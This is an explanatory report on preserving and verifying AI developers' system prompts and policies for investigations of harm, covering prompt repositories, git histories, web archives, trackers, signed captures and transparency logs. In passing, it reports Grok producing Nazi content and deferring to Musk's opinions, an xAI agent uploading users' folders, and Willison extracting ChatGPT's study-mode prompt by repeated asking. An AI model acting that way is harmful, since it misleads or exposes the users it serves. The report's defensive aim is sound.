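xAI may have changed the running prompt without copying the edit to GitHub. Willison suspected as much, calling the company's manual process "clearly not adequate" and urging it to publish each new prompt automatically on deployment. Or the line may have belonged to some component that xAI had never added to the repository. Either way, anyone who relied on GitHub that week would have examined the wrong sentences, as Willison did at first.

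The right sentence in the prompt might not have explained much by itself. In an objection that Willison added to the original post, Ian Bicking doubted that a prompt edit could push other companies' models into Nazism. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that developers initially train such models on unfiltered text from the internet. If they are right, the July output depended on Grok's weights and training as well as its prompt, and an investigator would need a record of all three.

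The repository was more useful a week later. xAI had found that Grok 4, when asked its surname, searched the web and picked up the MechaHitler meme, and that when asked for an opinion it sometimes looked up Musk's. The company changed the prompts and published the edits, so outsiders such as Willison could quote the new lines exactly. Willison also noticed that xAI later added "even when asked" to one of them. The history is therefore a good record of what xAI chose to publish, but the missing line from July shows that the running prompt could contain text that wasn't in the repository.

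By September 2026 xAI was no longer keeping its Grok prompt repository current. xAI's GitHub page lists the repository as last updated on November 18, 2025, while the company's coding agent and the code behind X's main feed both show updates on September 10, 2026. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a directory entry from around May 2026, calls the repository "actively updated" but dates its last commit to six months earlier. By then xAI had released Grok 4.20 and announced that it would retire Grok 3, Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast from its API on May 15, as Willison noted. At least one Grok prompt very likely changed during the ten months without an update, so for an investigation of a harm from the summer of 2026, the GitHub text is best treated as a guide to the 2025 system.

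### What Anthropic's archive covers

Anthropic has kept up its archive for longer. It began publishing the prompts for its consumer apps in August 2024 and promised to record future changes. The first entries, for three models, are all dated July 12, 2024, according to *Anthropic Release Notes* (Willison, 2024). The archive was originally a single page, *System Prompts*, with changes between versions in bold. By September 2026 each model had its own page, and some pages carried several dated versions.

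Reorganising an archive can make an entry hard to trace. In November 2025 Willison wrote that Anthropic had added a passage about rude users to the Haiku 4.5 prompt on November 19. In September 2026 Willison wrote that the Haiku 4.5 page held a prompt from October 15, 2025 and an updated one from January 18, 2026, but did not mention a November version. The later description may only be imprecise. A copy of the archive saved in December 2025 would settle whether an entry had gone missing.

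The larger limitation is that the archive is incomplete, as Anthropic now says itself. In the newest wording of *System prompts*, the archive's index page, Anthropic says it publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model, which it uses in "some chats with web search turned off". Other chats, including all those with web search on, use unpublished versions. Anthropic did not mention other versions in what appears to be the page's previous wording. Neither text is dated, so a reader can't tell whether the archive once covered every chat or whether Anthropic has only become more candid about what was always missing. If someone was harmed during a chat with web search on, the archived prompt at best closely resembles the one that was running.

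The archive also excludes the API and two of Anthropic's agents, Claude Cowork and Claude Code, so it does not record even large changes to those agents' prompts. According to The Decoder, Anthropic cut the Claude Code prompt by 80 percent because it found that the Fable generation of models worked better with fewer instructions.

Outsiders can partly make up for this with Claude Code, because it runs on the user's computer, where the user can intercept what it sends. Ecosyste.ms' *claude-code-changelog* lists a project, begun in August 2025, that tracks the prompts and feature switches in successive releases. Nobody outside Anthropic can track text that its servers add after a message arrives.

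### What a git history proves

Both the xAI repository and Willison's copies of Anthropic's prompts use git, the program most developers use to track versions of their files. Git stores a history as a chain of commits. Each commit contains a hash that fixes the contents of every file, the identifier of the commit before it, a name, a message and a date. Git hashes all of this to produce the commit's identifier.

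Take the rule about pharmacists again. A developer commits a first prompt in March, adds the rule in April and fixes a typo in May. If it later removes the rule from the April commit, that commit gets a new identifier. The May commit contains the old identifier, so it has to change too. Anyone who wrote down the May identifier at the time can therefore check the content and order of everything before it with one short string. (Git's default hash, SHA-1, is older and weaker than SHA-256, but a dishonest owner has much easier options than attacking it.)

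The dates are far less reliable, because git accepts whatever date the committer supplies. *Claude system prompts as a git timeline* (Willison, 2026) demonstrates this. In April 2026 Willison had Claude Code split Anthropic's page into separate files and commit each version with what Willison openly calls "fake git commit dates", matching the dates Anthropic had given. The resulting history shows prompt changes dated 2024, although it was created in 2026. Willison rebuilt the collection in September, again with back-dated commits.

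This method makes prompts easier to compare than scrolling through a web page does. But a developer facing a lawsuit could write a year's worth of prompts in an afternoon, date them month by month, and use the same method to produce a chain in which every hash is correct.

The owner of a repository can also replace a genuine chain with a new one. Later visitors see nothing wrong, and only someone with an older copy, or at least an older identifier, will notice the mismatch. xAI's prompts are fairly well protected against this because GitHub lists 500 forks, which are copies in other users' accounts. Each fork holds the history up to when its owner last updated it. To rule out the possibility that xAI published the July 2025 line and then erased it, for example, an investigator could look for a fork from that week.

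Willison's rebuilt collection supplies some of the missing evidence of when prompts were posted, because its software checks Anthropic's pages once a day. If Anthropic posted a prompt in October 2026 and dated it August, the daily checks should show that it wasn't there in September. For entries from before Willison began collecting, Anthropic is the only source for the dates unless someone else saved the page.

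### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic published Claude Fable 5 with a 319-page system card that disclosed the safeguard the company later reversed. A passage in the card described new measures against "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models, such as building their training software or designing chips for them. Ready, a blogger, drew attention to the passage, and Willison (2026) quoted it at length on June 10.

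Fable 5's safeguards for biology and cybersecurity openly passed a request to an older model. According to the card, the new safeguard would not be visible, and "Fable 5 will not fall back to a different model". Anthropic would instead make the answers less effective, for example by rewriting the prompt, using steering vectors (numbers added to the model's internal activity to push it in some direction) or fine-tuning a small set of weights. Anthropic expected the measure to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

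News reports disagree about what happened to those requests because Anthropic changed the safeguard from weakening answers to rerouting requests. Fortune (2026) reported on June 10 that the model still answered, with its effectiveness limited. A day later in the same outlet, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Fable 5 would default to a less capable model. This matches Anthropic's June 10 announcement that flagged requests would in future "visibly fall back to Opus 4.8". The original card rules out such a fallback for the first version, and Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* independently quotes the same passage.

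A rerouted request leaves a notice in the transcript, but a weakened answer looks like an ordinary poor one. Even a complete record of the conversation would not show whether the safeguard had acted or the model had done badly. Only Anthropic's internal records could show that. The archived Fable 5 prompt would not have helped either, because it doesn't mention the safeguard, and rewriting the prompt was one of the methods Anthropic had listed.

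In a statement that Willison reproduces, Anthropic said it had hidden the safeguard so that it could target it more narrowly and release it sooner with few false alarms. A visible safeguard takes longer to develop because it has to withstand people probing it for weaknesses. Anthropic called its decision to hide the safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

Anthropic also amended the card and marked the changes. The title page of its *System Card* (2026) is still dated June 9, but a changelog on the next page has entries for June 11 and June 25. In the June 11 entry, Anthropic lists the sections it rewrote to describe the new fallback. It also says it removed a footnote about the alignment of models with the earlier safeguard and kept a discussion of how that safeguard related to the model's welfare. The June 25 entry includes a correction to the executive summary, changing the estimate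 of alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the report.

This changelog is much better than OpenAI's one-line note on its 2024 policy, but it omits the old passage and the fact that the first safeguard was invisible. A reader who wants the original wording has to find a saved copy or a blog that quoted it.

The amended card may also have described the new behaviour before the system had it. The card included the change by June 11, but Anthropic promised the visible version "starting this week", with part of the change for API customers following "in the next few days". If a customer got a suspiciously bad answer on June 12 to a question about training software, neither document would show which safeguard had handled the request.

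### Who else publishes prompts, and the case for secrecy

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (November 2025) credited only Anthropic and xAI with publishing the prompts of their leading systems. It found no such transparency at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. In April 2026, Willison called Anthropic the only major developer to publish the prompts of its chat products. That overlooks xAI's repository, but it is close to true if an abandoned repository doesn't count.

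Developers are more open about coding tools that run on the customer's machine. OpenAI publishes prompts for Codex, including an instruction not to mention goblins or raccoons unless they are relevant, and the French company Mistral publishes prompts for its Vibe tool. In July 2026 xAI released all the code for its agent Grok Build after users found that it could upload entire folders of their files to the company's storage (Willison, 2026, *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*). An investigator can't learn from these releases what instructions the companies gave their chat assistants.

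The best reason for secrecy is that people who know exactly how a defence works can look for ways round it, which is the reason Anthropic gave for its hidden safeguard. Anthropic applies the same reasoning to child safety in its Fable 5 prompt, where it tells Claude not to explain which cues led to a refusal because that would teach users to rephrase the request. Yet Anthropic publishes this instruction and the rules around it, and withholds narrower details such as the wording of its reminders. A company can evidently protect its detection methods without withholding the entire prompt.

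Keeping system prompts secret also does little to stop attackers and competitors. When OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT in 2025, Willison asked for its instructions in several ways and got the same text each time. Extracted text like this is good enough for an attacker or a competitor, but an investigator needs to know that the wording is exact and when it was in force, and extraction can't establish either.

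Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok, shows how doubtful extracted text can be. A user reported in July 2025 that it refused to reveal its prompt. Willison first took this for a deliberate restriction, then learned that the screen might be failing to display part of the reply. Willison later wondered whether one apparently successful extraction had produced only the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, which the system might have found through a search.

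A published prompt can also embarrass a company. Anthropic added a long section on refusing to reproduce song lyrics within days of news that two music publishers were suing it, and Willison doubted that this was a coincidence. Lawyers might well prefer to keep such edits private, but a court may need to know what the assistant's instructions were before and after the complaint, which is a reason to preserve both versions.

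Babuschkin once argued on xAI's behalf that users should be able to see what the company was asking Grok to do, writing, "We do not protect our system prompts for a reason". The post has since been deleted, but another person's screenshot of it survives.

Even a developer that accepts the case for secrecy could deposit a hash of each complete prompt on the day it goes live and release the text once a newer prompt replaces it. Attackers would then learn only about defences that were no longer running.

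## Web archives and policy trackers

Investigators can often recover a developer's old wording from copies saved outside the company. Web archives save huge numbers of pages, while policy trackers recheck a short list of documents on a schedule. An investigator still has to find out whether a capture exists for the right day, and whether the archived page, as displayed now, matches what the developer's server sent that day.

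### From request to replay

Suppose the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of saved pages, captures the policy with the rule about pharmacists at noon GMT on June 3, 2026. A program called a crawler takes the policy's address from a queue and requests the page, much as a browser would. The developer's server returns a status code, some headers (short lines of technical information) and the HTML (the page's text and formatting instructions). The crawler saves the request and the response in a WARC file, the usual format for archived web material. It then searches the HTML for new addresses, including those of images and scripts, and adds them to the queue.

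The archive indexes each stored response by address and time. Wikipedia's *Help:Using the Wayback Machine* explains that a Wayback link contains a 14-digit date and time followed by the original address. For this capture, the number would be 20260603120000. If the archive has no capture from the requested time, it redirects the reader to the nearest one. Someone who enters the date of an accident may therefore be reading a policy from three weeks later, and needs to check the date on the page that opens.

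Showing the page again is called replay. The archive's software takes the HTML out of the WARC file, adds a banner, and rewrites the links so that images and scripts load from the archive instead of the live web. The parts of a replayed page were often saved at different times. In *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web*, Aturban, Klein and colleagues describe a logo that the crawler saved three minutes after the page around it, and they found that such gaps can run to years. This hardly matters for a policy in plain text, but it could for a page that shows a model's test scores in an image. Many archives also offer the raw HTML without these changes, and that version is usually better to keep as evidence.

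### Trackers that compare the text

A policy tracker downloads the same documents at set intervals, extracts the policy text from the surrounding menus and footers, and compares it with the last version, so readers don't have to compare versions themselves. If the text differs, the tracker stores a new dated version and can show which lines changed.

Open Terms Archive, a project that records the terms of online services, runs a collection for generative AI. It covers 56 documents from 12 services, which a server in Bremen, Germany, checks twice a day. Tracking began on November 11, 2025. Researchers at the University of Bremen reuse the data in a long-term archive of platform policies.

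An earlier Open Terms Archive collection was much broader, with 141 documents from 48 services, also checked twice a day. The law school clinic at Sciences Po in Paris started it on September 26, 2023, to study how AI services responded to draft regulation, and volunteers later took it over. It ended on December 1, 2025. The two collections overlap by about three weeks, but at least 36 of the 48 services are missing from the new one. For a smaller developer, an investigator may find two captures a day for 2024 but only occasional Wayback captures for 2026.

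The server's location also matters, because a company can show German visitors its European terms, and a claimant in Ohio may need a capture from a server in the United States. The schedule doesn't guarantee a capture every 12 hours, because the software can stop collecting some documents properly. Both collections ask volunteers to help restore these "failing terms".

ConductAtlas, which hashes each version it records, lists a first capture of OpenAI's usage policy on May 11, 2026, a change to the page's language menu on May 23, and one modified sentence on June 25. The public entry for June doesn't show which of the 34 sentences OpenAI modified, because side-by-side comparison requires the service's "Monitor" plan.

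### The chance of missing a short change

Suppose a company replaces a policy for three hours and then restores the old text. A tracker that visits every 12 hours catches the change only if a visit falls within those three hours. If the edit is equally likely to begin at any point between visits, the chance of catching it is 3/12, or one in four. In general, a tracker that visits every *T* hours has a *d*/*T* chance of catching an edit that lasts *d* hours, and it is certain to catch the edit if *d* is at least *T*.

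This assumes that the visits are evenly spaced and always succeed, that the company didn't time its edit around them, and that its server shows the tracker the same text as everyone else. If one visit in ten fails at random, the chance drops to 22.5%. Uneven spacing doesn't change the chance of catching a three-hour edit as long as the visits are at least three hours apart, but it lowers the chance for longer edits.

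Deliberate timing is a more serious problem. A company that knew the schedule could post the text just after one visit and remove it before the next, and the tracker would never see it. Visiting at random times, twice a day on average, prevents this and only slightly lowers the chance of catching an innocent three-hour edit, to about 22%. Adding a second tracker helps more, because two that run independently every 12 hours would catch the edit 44% of the time, and two running exactly six hours apart would catch it half the time.

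General archives usually leave longer gaps. Artificial Wasteland's *When the Wall Went Up*, a September 2026 study, measured some of these gaps while trying to date changes to robots.txt, the file that lists where crawlers may go on a site. For 55 sites, the Wayback Machine had one capture from before the site began refusing the project's crawler and one from after. The median gap between them was 4.1 days, but a tenth were longer than 69 days and the longest was almost four years. The figures give only a rough idea of the gaps for policy pages, which the archive may capture more or less often.

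| How long the edit stays online | Captures every 12 hours | Every 4.1 days | Every 69 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8% | 1% | 0.06% |
| 3 hours | 25% | 3% | 0.2% |
| 1 day | 100% | 24% | 1.4% |
| 1 week | 100% | 100% | 10% |

Most policy revisions last for months, so an archive will rarely miss one, but the gap between captures limits how precisely anyone can date it. If the rule about pharmacists appears in the June 3 capture but not in the next one, on June 7, a court can't determine from the archive which text applied to a patient harmed on June 5. A tracker that checks twice a day would narrow the uncertainty to about 12 hours.

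### Why a replayed page isn't proof

In April 2018 the American television host Joy-Ann Reid and her lawyers claimed that someone had compromised her old blog, its archived copies, or both. The Internet Archive denied that anyone had hacked its copies. Aturban and colleagues point out that the archive would have had a stronger case if an independent service had been checking the copies all along. An AI developer could make the same claim about an embarrassing old policy, and archived pages do come up as evidence in court.

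The obvious check is to replay the capture and hash it, then repeat this later. Aturban and colleagues tested this on 16,627 captures from 17 public archives. Between November 16, 2017 and January 11, 2019, they loaded each capture 39 times in an automated Chrome browser and saved every file that made up the page. They hashed the files and combined the hashes into one for the page. They left out the archives' banners and used raw files where they could, so that routine edits by the archives wouldn't count as changes.

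Only 11.55% of the captures gave the same hash on all 39 loads. About 16% gave a new hash on every load. The hashes of roughly 40% had already changed by the second load, on November 18, 2017.

Most of the causes they describe are innocent. One saved page contained a script that picked one of three banner pictures at random. Another page was missing an image on November 17, but the request for it prompted the Internet Archive to fetch it from the live web, so it was there the next day. A security service used by one archive disguised email addresses differently on each visit. Software upgrades also changed what some archives displayed. For about four years, the Wayback Machine couldn't properly replay copies of CNN's front page saved after November 1, 2016, although it held the files.

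The test counted a different picture or redirect as much as a different sentence, so the 88% doesn't measure how often an archived page's wording changes. A plain policy page would probably change less often than the typical page in the sample, which had 32 embedded files. But a hash that changes for so many harmless reasons is useless for detecting tampering, because nobody could tell a forger's change from the others.

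Hashing less of the page, however, can leave tampering undetected. Aturban, Nelson and Weigle (2017), in *Difficulties of Timestamping Archived Web Pages*, set up a private archive, saved a NASA page on carbon dioxide, and tampered with the copy. Changing the reading in the text from 406.31 to 270.31 parts per million changed the hash of the HTML, but altering a graph did not, because the graph was a separate image file. A tracker that keeps only the extracted text would also miss a change to a chart of safety results.

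The stored WARC file is much easier to check, since it doesn't change when someone views it. The Internet Archive publishes hashes for its WARC files but generally doesn't let the public download the files, so outsiders can't recompute the hashes.

Replay can also show readers the wrong content even when the archive hasn't tampered with anything. In the 2017–2019 study, a request for a page saved on August 28, 2008 returned that page, but six weeks later the same request led to a different text, from November 2009. Some saved scripts fetch material from the live web, so a reader may see a current image inside an old page.

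The site's owner may also interfere with the archived record. In *The Power to Never Be Wrong*, Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues (2025) tested eight archives using websites they had built. The researchers could recognise the archives' crawlers, which would let an owner send a crawler one page and human visitors another. In seven of the eight archives, an owner who had prepared the page before it was captured could also change how the saved copy looked later. The exception was archive.today, which removes scripts from its copies.

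The researchers demonstrated these methods on their own sites and did not accuse any AI company of using them. They told the archives about the methods in April 2025, and Perma.cc, run by Harvard's law library, soon issued patches. Planting code in a policy page would be risky for a developer because an expert might find it in the saved file, but sending the crawler a different page leaves no such trace. The best protection is a second capture from something other than a known archive crawler, such as a reader's ordinary browser.

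### The archive that edited its own pages

In February 2026 the threat came from an archive's operator. Archive.today, which is unrelated to the Internet Archive, saves pages on request, and whoever runs it has kept their identity hidden. The blogger Jani Patokallio looked into who that might be in a 2023 post. In January 2026 archive.today added a script to one of its pages that made visitors' browsers load Patokallio's blog in the background, apparently to overwhelm it.

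Wikipedia's editors began formally discussing on February 7 whether to keep linking to Archive.today. Many opposed a ban because some sources survived nowhere else. On February 18, editors found that the site's operator had altered saved pages, according to Mitchsavl's *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content*. In captures of someone else's blog post, the operator had replaced the name "Nora", part of an alias linked to the operator, with "Jani Patokallio". Tom's Hardware reports in *Wikipedia officially blacklists all links to Archive Today over bizarre DDOS attack* that the change made it look as if Patokallio had commented there.

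The original post had gone offline, so editors couldn't compare it with archive.today's copy. One editor relied on a capture of the altered copy held by Megalodon, a Japanese archive. In a part of the discussion that XLE reposted on a forum, the editor pointed out that Patokallio had earlier quoted the same post in a blog article, and that the quotation didn't match the version containing Patokallio's name. The editor added that Patokallio would surely have mentioned being named. Posts by wuschel, verteu and ndiddy on another forum link to a second Megalodon capture and describe similar changes to account names in saved social media pages, but this evidence is weaker.

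Editors needed both Megalodon's captures, which showed what archive.today was displaying in February 2026, and the quotation, which showed that the post had once read differently. The captures became more important when the operator reversed the edits, because archive.today's own pages no longer showed the tampering.

Wikipedia closed the discussion on February 20, and its editors agreed to remove the links and eventually block new ones. Tom's Hardware reported that there were 695,000 links on 400,000 pages and that an estimated 15% of the links had no replacement. French Wikipedia followed, but an administrator declined to block the site across all Wikimedia projects on the basis of one wiki's decision. According to Wikipedia, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had said it was ready to act whatever the editors decided.

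Some editors thought this went too far. One objected in the comments under Mitchsavl's article that a single case in unusual circumstances is little evidence about hundreds of thousands of other links. Most of the captures are probably unaltered, since the operator had no reason to change them, but a reader can't tell from a capture whether it was altered. An investigator can reasonably use an archive.today page as a lead to other evidence, but shouldn't rely on it alone to support a disputed sentence. Kirchner and colleagues found that archive.today was the only archive whose captures site owners couldn't rewrite. This case shows that its operator could, and did.

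### Signed captures

A signed capture makes later editing detectable. WACZ (Web Archive Collection Zipped) is a format that packs the WARC data, the index and a description of the collection into one file that anyone can store and replay. In the signed version, each part is tied to the next:

1. A manifest lists every file in the package with its hash.
2. A small second file holds the hash of the manifest and a signature on that hash.
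3. An outside authority adds a trusted timestamp to the signature.

If someone later changes "must" to "may" in the saved policy, the policy's hash no longer matches the one in the manifest. If they also edit the manifest to match, the manifest's own hash changes and the signature no longer verifies.

Whoever makes the capture signs it, or has a trusted outside service do so. *WACZ Signing and Verification* (Kreymer, Cushman and Summers) allows two kinds of signature. An anonymous signature contains only a public key, so a reader has to learn from elsewhere whose key it is. The other kind uses a key certified for a web domain, such as a university library's, so the reader can tell which organisation signed. Only the second kind includes a timestamp, and anyone checking the file has to confirm that the claimed creation time is within ten minutes of it. The Harvard Library Innovation Lab has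 published software for signing and timestamping.

Signatures like these would have made archive.today's edits much harder to hide. The operator could have signed the altered page, but an honest timestamp authority would have dated the new signature February 2026, not the day of the original capture.

The signature can't prove that the developer's server sent the page. The "unbreakable digital chain of custody" promised in Starling Lab's *Authenticated Web Archives* starts only when someone signs the file. If that person altered the policy before signing it, the package would still pass every check.

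Ordinary HTTPS, the encrypted connection that browsers use, doesn't let a third party verify that a recorded page came from the server. The server proves its identity at the start of the connection, and the two sides agree on secret keys that protect everything they send afterwards, including the page. Because only the browser and the server have these keys, the browser can verify that the page came from the server. But the browser's owner could use the same keys to protect a made-up page, and a third party who sees the recording couldn't tell it from the real one. Kreymer and colleagues mention a proposed remedy called signed exchanges, in which the server signs the page itself. It works only if the developer adopts it, and a developer worried about its old promises has little reason to do so.

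A signed capture is only as trustworthy as the person or organisation that made it, but forgery is less likely when the capture predates the harm. If a library signed and timestamped a policy in March and the harm happened in June, a forger would have needed to know in March which sentence would matter. Matching captures from two unrelated signers make forgery even less likely.

### Sites that shut the archives out

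Signatures cannot help if an archive's crawler is unable to collect the page. In 2025 Reddit barred the Wayback Machine over concerns about AI companies. In January 2026 the journalism site Nieman Lab reported that large news publishers, including The Guardian, USA Today Co. and The New York Times, were blocking the Internet Archive's crawlers. The publishers feared that AI companies would collect their articles from the archive to train models.

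The blocking is clearly widespread, but the counts since then measure different things, so they can't be used to measure its growth. In April, Lozo (2026), in *News outlets like NYT and USA Today are blocking the Internet Archive’s*, cited Wired's figure of 241 sites, including those of 23 news organisations. On May 20, Deck and Tameez (2026), in *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access*, counted more than 340 local American outlets, many of them owned by chains such as McClatchy, Advance Local and Tribune Publishing. European media are also blocking the Archive, according to heise online's *Fighting AI training*.

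No publisher confirmed to Deck and Tameez that an AI company had taken its articles from the archive, and Deck later said that many publishers had acted as a precaution. On a page for publishers and readers, the Internet Archive calls the concerns unfounded and says it limits how fast anyone can download and monitors for scraping. Calling them unfounded goes a little too far. Publishers may have no evidence because scraping through an archive is hard for them to see, and their worry about what could happen is reasonable.

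The blocking particularly harms the record of AI companies. Several of the deleted promises described earlier are easy to prove because journalists quoted the old wording, but news articles can disappear as easily as policies. Many users first report odd chatbot behaviour on Reddit. If news sites and Reddit block archives and later lose or edit their pages, investigators will have fewer independent copies to compare with the developer's account. The Internet Archive cites a Pew Research Center study that found 38% of web pages from 2013 were gone a decade later.

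### What can be saved from AI developers' own sites

Archives and trackers can capture ordinary policy pages on AI developers' sites. Open Terms Archive collects dozens of such documents every day, and ConductAtlas has dated versions from both OpenAI and Anthropic. The counts of blocked sites cover publishers and Reddit, not AI developers. A developer could still block crawlers or ask an archive to exclude its pages. Archiveteam's *List of websites excluded from the Wayback Machine*, which volunteers revised in August 2026, is one place to look for a missing site.

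PDFs are in some ways easier to preserve than web pages. A PDF is a single file, and archives normally return it without the links and banners they add to HTML, so an investigator can compare its hash with that of a copy downloaded at the time. The archive still has to save the file between revisions to capture every version. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 went through two rounds of edits in June but kept its original date. A crawler that first saved the file in July would have only the third version, with the first version's date on it.

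Other parts of the claim record are harder to reach:

- **Logins.** A public crawler has no account, so it can't see customer contracts, administrators' settings or warnings shown only to signed-in users.
- **Apps.** A notice on a phone screen may have no web address for a crawler to request.
- **Scripts.** Some pages load their text only after a reader clicks a heading or picks a country. If the crawler doesn't do the same, the capture may contain the heading with nothing under it.

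A user who can see such a page in a browser can record it with an extension such as ArchiveWeb.page, which produces a WACZ file. The extension signs the file with an anonymous key, so the user has to show whose key it was. They also have to persuade others that they didn't alter the page before signing. The recording may also contain the user's name and private conversations, which makes it awkward to put in a public archive. For notices inside an app, a screen recording is often the only copy an outsider can make.

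## Append-only cryptographic logs

Archives preserve only what an outsider happened to save. With an append-only log, the developer submits each version of a document when it takes effect, and anyone can check later whether somebody has removed, altered or reordered entries.

Suppose a developer has issued four versions of its usage policy. The January text, d0, doesn't mention medicines. In March, d1 adds that the assistant "must" refer dosage questions to a pharmacist. In June, d2 changes "must" to "may", and in September, d3 adds a section on elections. If a patient was harmed in April, the developer has a motive to go back and change "must" to "may" in d1.

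### From a chain to a tree

The simplest such log is a hash chain, in which each hash covers both the new entry and the hash before it. With H for a hash function such as SHA-256 and | for joining two pieces of data, the chain for the four policies is:

```
c0 = H(d0)
c1 = H(c0 | d1)
c2 = H(c1 | d2)
c3 = H(c2 | d3)
```

Any hash chain, including the one formed by Git's commits, can be rewritten by whoever holds all of it. Changing "must" to "may" in d1 changes c1, c2 and c3, but the holder can recompute all three in seconds, and only someone who recorded an old hash will notice.

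"How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document", a 1991 paper by Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, proposed that a timestamping service include data from the previous customer's certificate in each new one. To backdate a document, the service would have to change certificates that other customers already held. Haber and Stornetta later founded a company that printed a hash in *The New York Times* every week, so a forger would also have had to alter the copies of the newspaper in libraries.

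Checking an entry in a chain also takes a lot of data. To prove that the entry belongs, the keeper has to supply a hash for every later entry. For an entry halfway along a chain of a million, that is about 500,000 hashes, or 16 megabytes. In 2009 Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach showed how a log could instead use a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one is left. Hicks describes how their version, the history tree, grows from left to right as entries arrive. Certificate Transparency, the public logging system for website certificates, uses nearly the same structure.

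For the four policies, the tree looks like this:

```
             root
           /      \
        h01        h23
       /   \      /   \
     h0    h1   h2    h3
     |     |    |     |
     d0    d1   d2    d3

h0   = H(00 | d0), and likewise for h1, h2 and h3
h01  = H(01 | h0 | h1)
h23  = H(01 | h2 | h3)
root = H(01 | h01 | h23)
```

The hashes of the documents are the leaves, and the hashes above them are nodes. The log adds a zero byte before each document it hashes and a one byte before each pair of hashes it combines. In a draft of the Certificate Transparency standard, Laurie explains that these different prefixes are needed to stop a second set of data from giving the same root. Without them, someone could join h0 and h1, call the result a document, do the same with h2 and h3, and present a log of two nonsense entries with the same root as the real log of four.

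The log's operator signs the root together with the number of entries. This signed summary is called a checkpoint, or a signed tree head in Certificate Transparency. Anyone who keeps a checkpoint can later check whether the operator has changed or removed any of the entries it covers.

### Two short proofs

Suppose another patient is harmed in July, and the developer wants to prove to a court that d2 was in the log. It hands over d2 with two hashes, h3 and h01, which form an *inclusion proof*. The court's expert hashes d2 to get h2, combines h2 with h3 to get h23, and combines h01 with h23 to get a root. If this root matches the one in the checkpoint, d2 is the third entry. The expert doesn't need to see the other three documents.

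If the developer controls the log and edits d1, the edit changes h1, h01 and the root, but not h2, h3 or h23. The old proof for d2 still leads to the old root. A new proof would have to contain the new h01, so it would lead to a root that doesn't match the checkpoint anyone else has saved.

A *consistency proof* shows that a later log contains everything in an earlier one, in the same order. When the log held only three policies, h2 had no partner, so the root was H(01 | h01 | h2). To prove that the log of four extends the log of three, the operator supplies h01, h2 and h3. The checker makes two calculations:

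1. Combine h01 with h2, which should give the old root.
2. Combine h2 with h3, then h01 with the result, which should give the new root.

If the developer had rewritten d1 between the two checkpoints, it would need to break the hash function to produce an h01 that fits both roots.

An inclusion proof needs about log<sub>2</sub>(*n*) hashes for a log of *n* entries, so doubling the log adds one hash. For a million entries, that is 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes. *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (Cheval, Moreira and Ryan, 2023) explains that consistency proofs grow equally slowly.

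### Split views and witnesses

Neither proof stops an operator from keeping two logs, one in which d1 contains "must" and another in which it contains "may". Each is a valid tree with its own signed checkpoints. If the operator always shows the first to archives and the second to courts, every reader's consistency checks will pass. This is a split view. It violates what transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* calls global consistency, the requirement that everyone who visits the log sees the same list.

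Readers can catch an operator that shows them different versions of the log by comparing their checkpoints. Two checkpoints with the same number of entries but different roots, both signed with the operator's key, prove that it cheated. But a court and an archive, for example, have no particular reason to compare checkpoints.

Witnesses make the comparison routine. When the log grows, the operator sends each witness the new checkpoint and a consistency proof from the last checkpoint that witness saw. If the proof is valid, the witness signs the new checkpoint and stores it in place of the old one. Readers accept only checkpoints with enough of these signatures. A witness stores a single checkpoint per log and never reads the entries, so it needs few resources. *Building a Transparent Keyserver* (Valsorda) works through an example of adding a log to a directory of encryption keys, in which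 collecting the signatures takes less than a second.

If readers require *k* signatures from *n* witnesses, a split view becomes possible once 2*k* − *n* of the witnesses are dishonest. Valsorda's example uses three witnesses and requires two signatures, so one dishonest witness is enough. It can sign both histories while one honest witness signs the first and the other signs the second, which gives each history two signatures.

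| Signatures required | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 0 | 7 |
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 of 10 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 3 | 1 |

If signatures from any three of ten witnesses are enough, the operator could get one history signed by three honest witnesses and a different one by three others. Valsorda warns about this and says that monitors would then need signatures from at least eight of the ten. In the two-of-three example, Valsorda's organisation, Geomys, runs both the log and one of the witnesses, so it could in principle produce a split view on its own. That hardly matters for a demonstration, but an operator should not control any of the witnesses for a log that might be used against it.

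An operator can also hide recent entries by showing a reader an old checkpoint, which is genuine and fully signed. Readers can detect this by checking the date on the witnesses' signatures. Valsorda's log issues a fresh checkpoint at least once a day, even when it has no new entries, so one more than a day old is suspicious. The original monitoring code lacked this check, which Valsorda later added in about 15 lines.

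Witnesses confirm only that everyone sees the same log. Monitors download the entries and check whether their contents are acceptable. For a policy log, a monitor would compare each entry with the developer's website and report any broken promise or missing version.

### What Certificate Transparency has caught and missed

Browsers use a website's certificate to identify the site's public key. Hundreds of organizations, called certificate authorities, can issue these certificates. A bank, for example, used to have no reliable way of learning that an authority had issued a certificate for its site to a stranger, who could then impersonate the site.

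Certificate authorities now submit their certificates to public logs. Each log returns a signed promise to include the certificate, typically within 24 hours, and the major browsers require promises from at least two logs before they accept a certificate. A bank, or a monitoring service it hires, can search the logs for certificates that carry its name.

The best-known case of a log exposing improper certificates involved Symantec, then a large certificate authority. In 2015 Google found a certificate for google.com in the logs that it had never requested, issued by Symantec's Thawte brand. More improper certificates were found, and in 2017 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting Symantec's certificates. The log provided the evidence, but Google was also checking it for its own name and controlled a browser that could penalize Symantec. Most people harmed by a chatbot are not checking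 a log for entries that concern them and have no comparable power over the company responsible.

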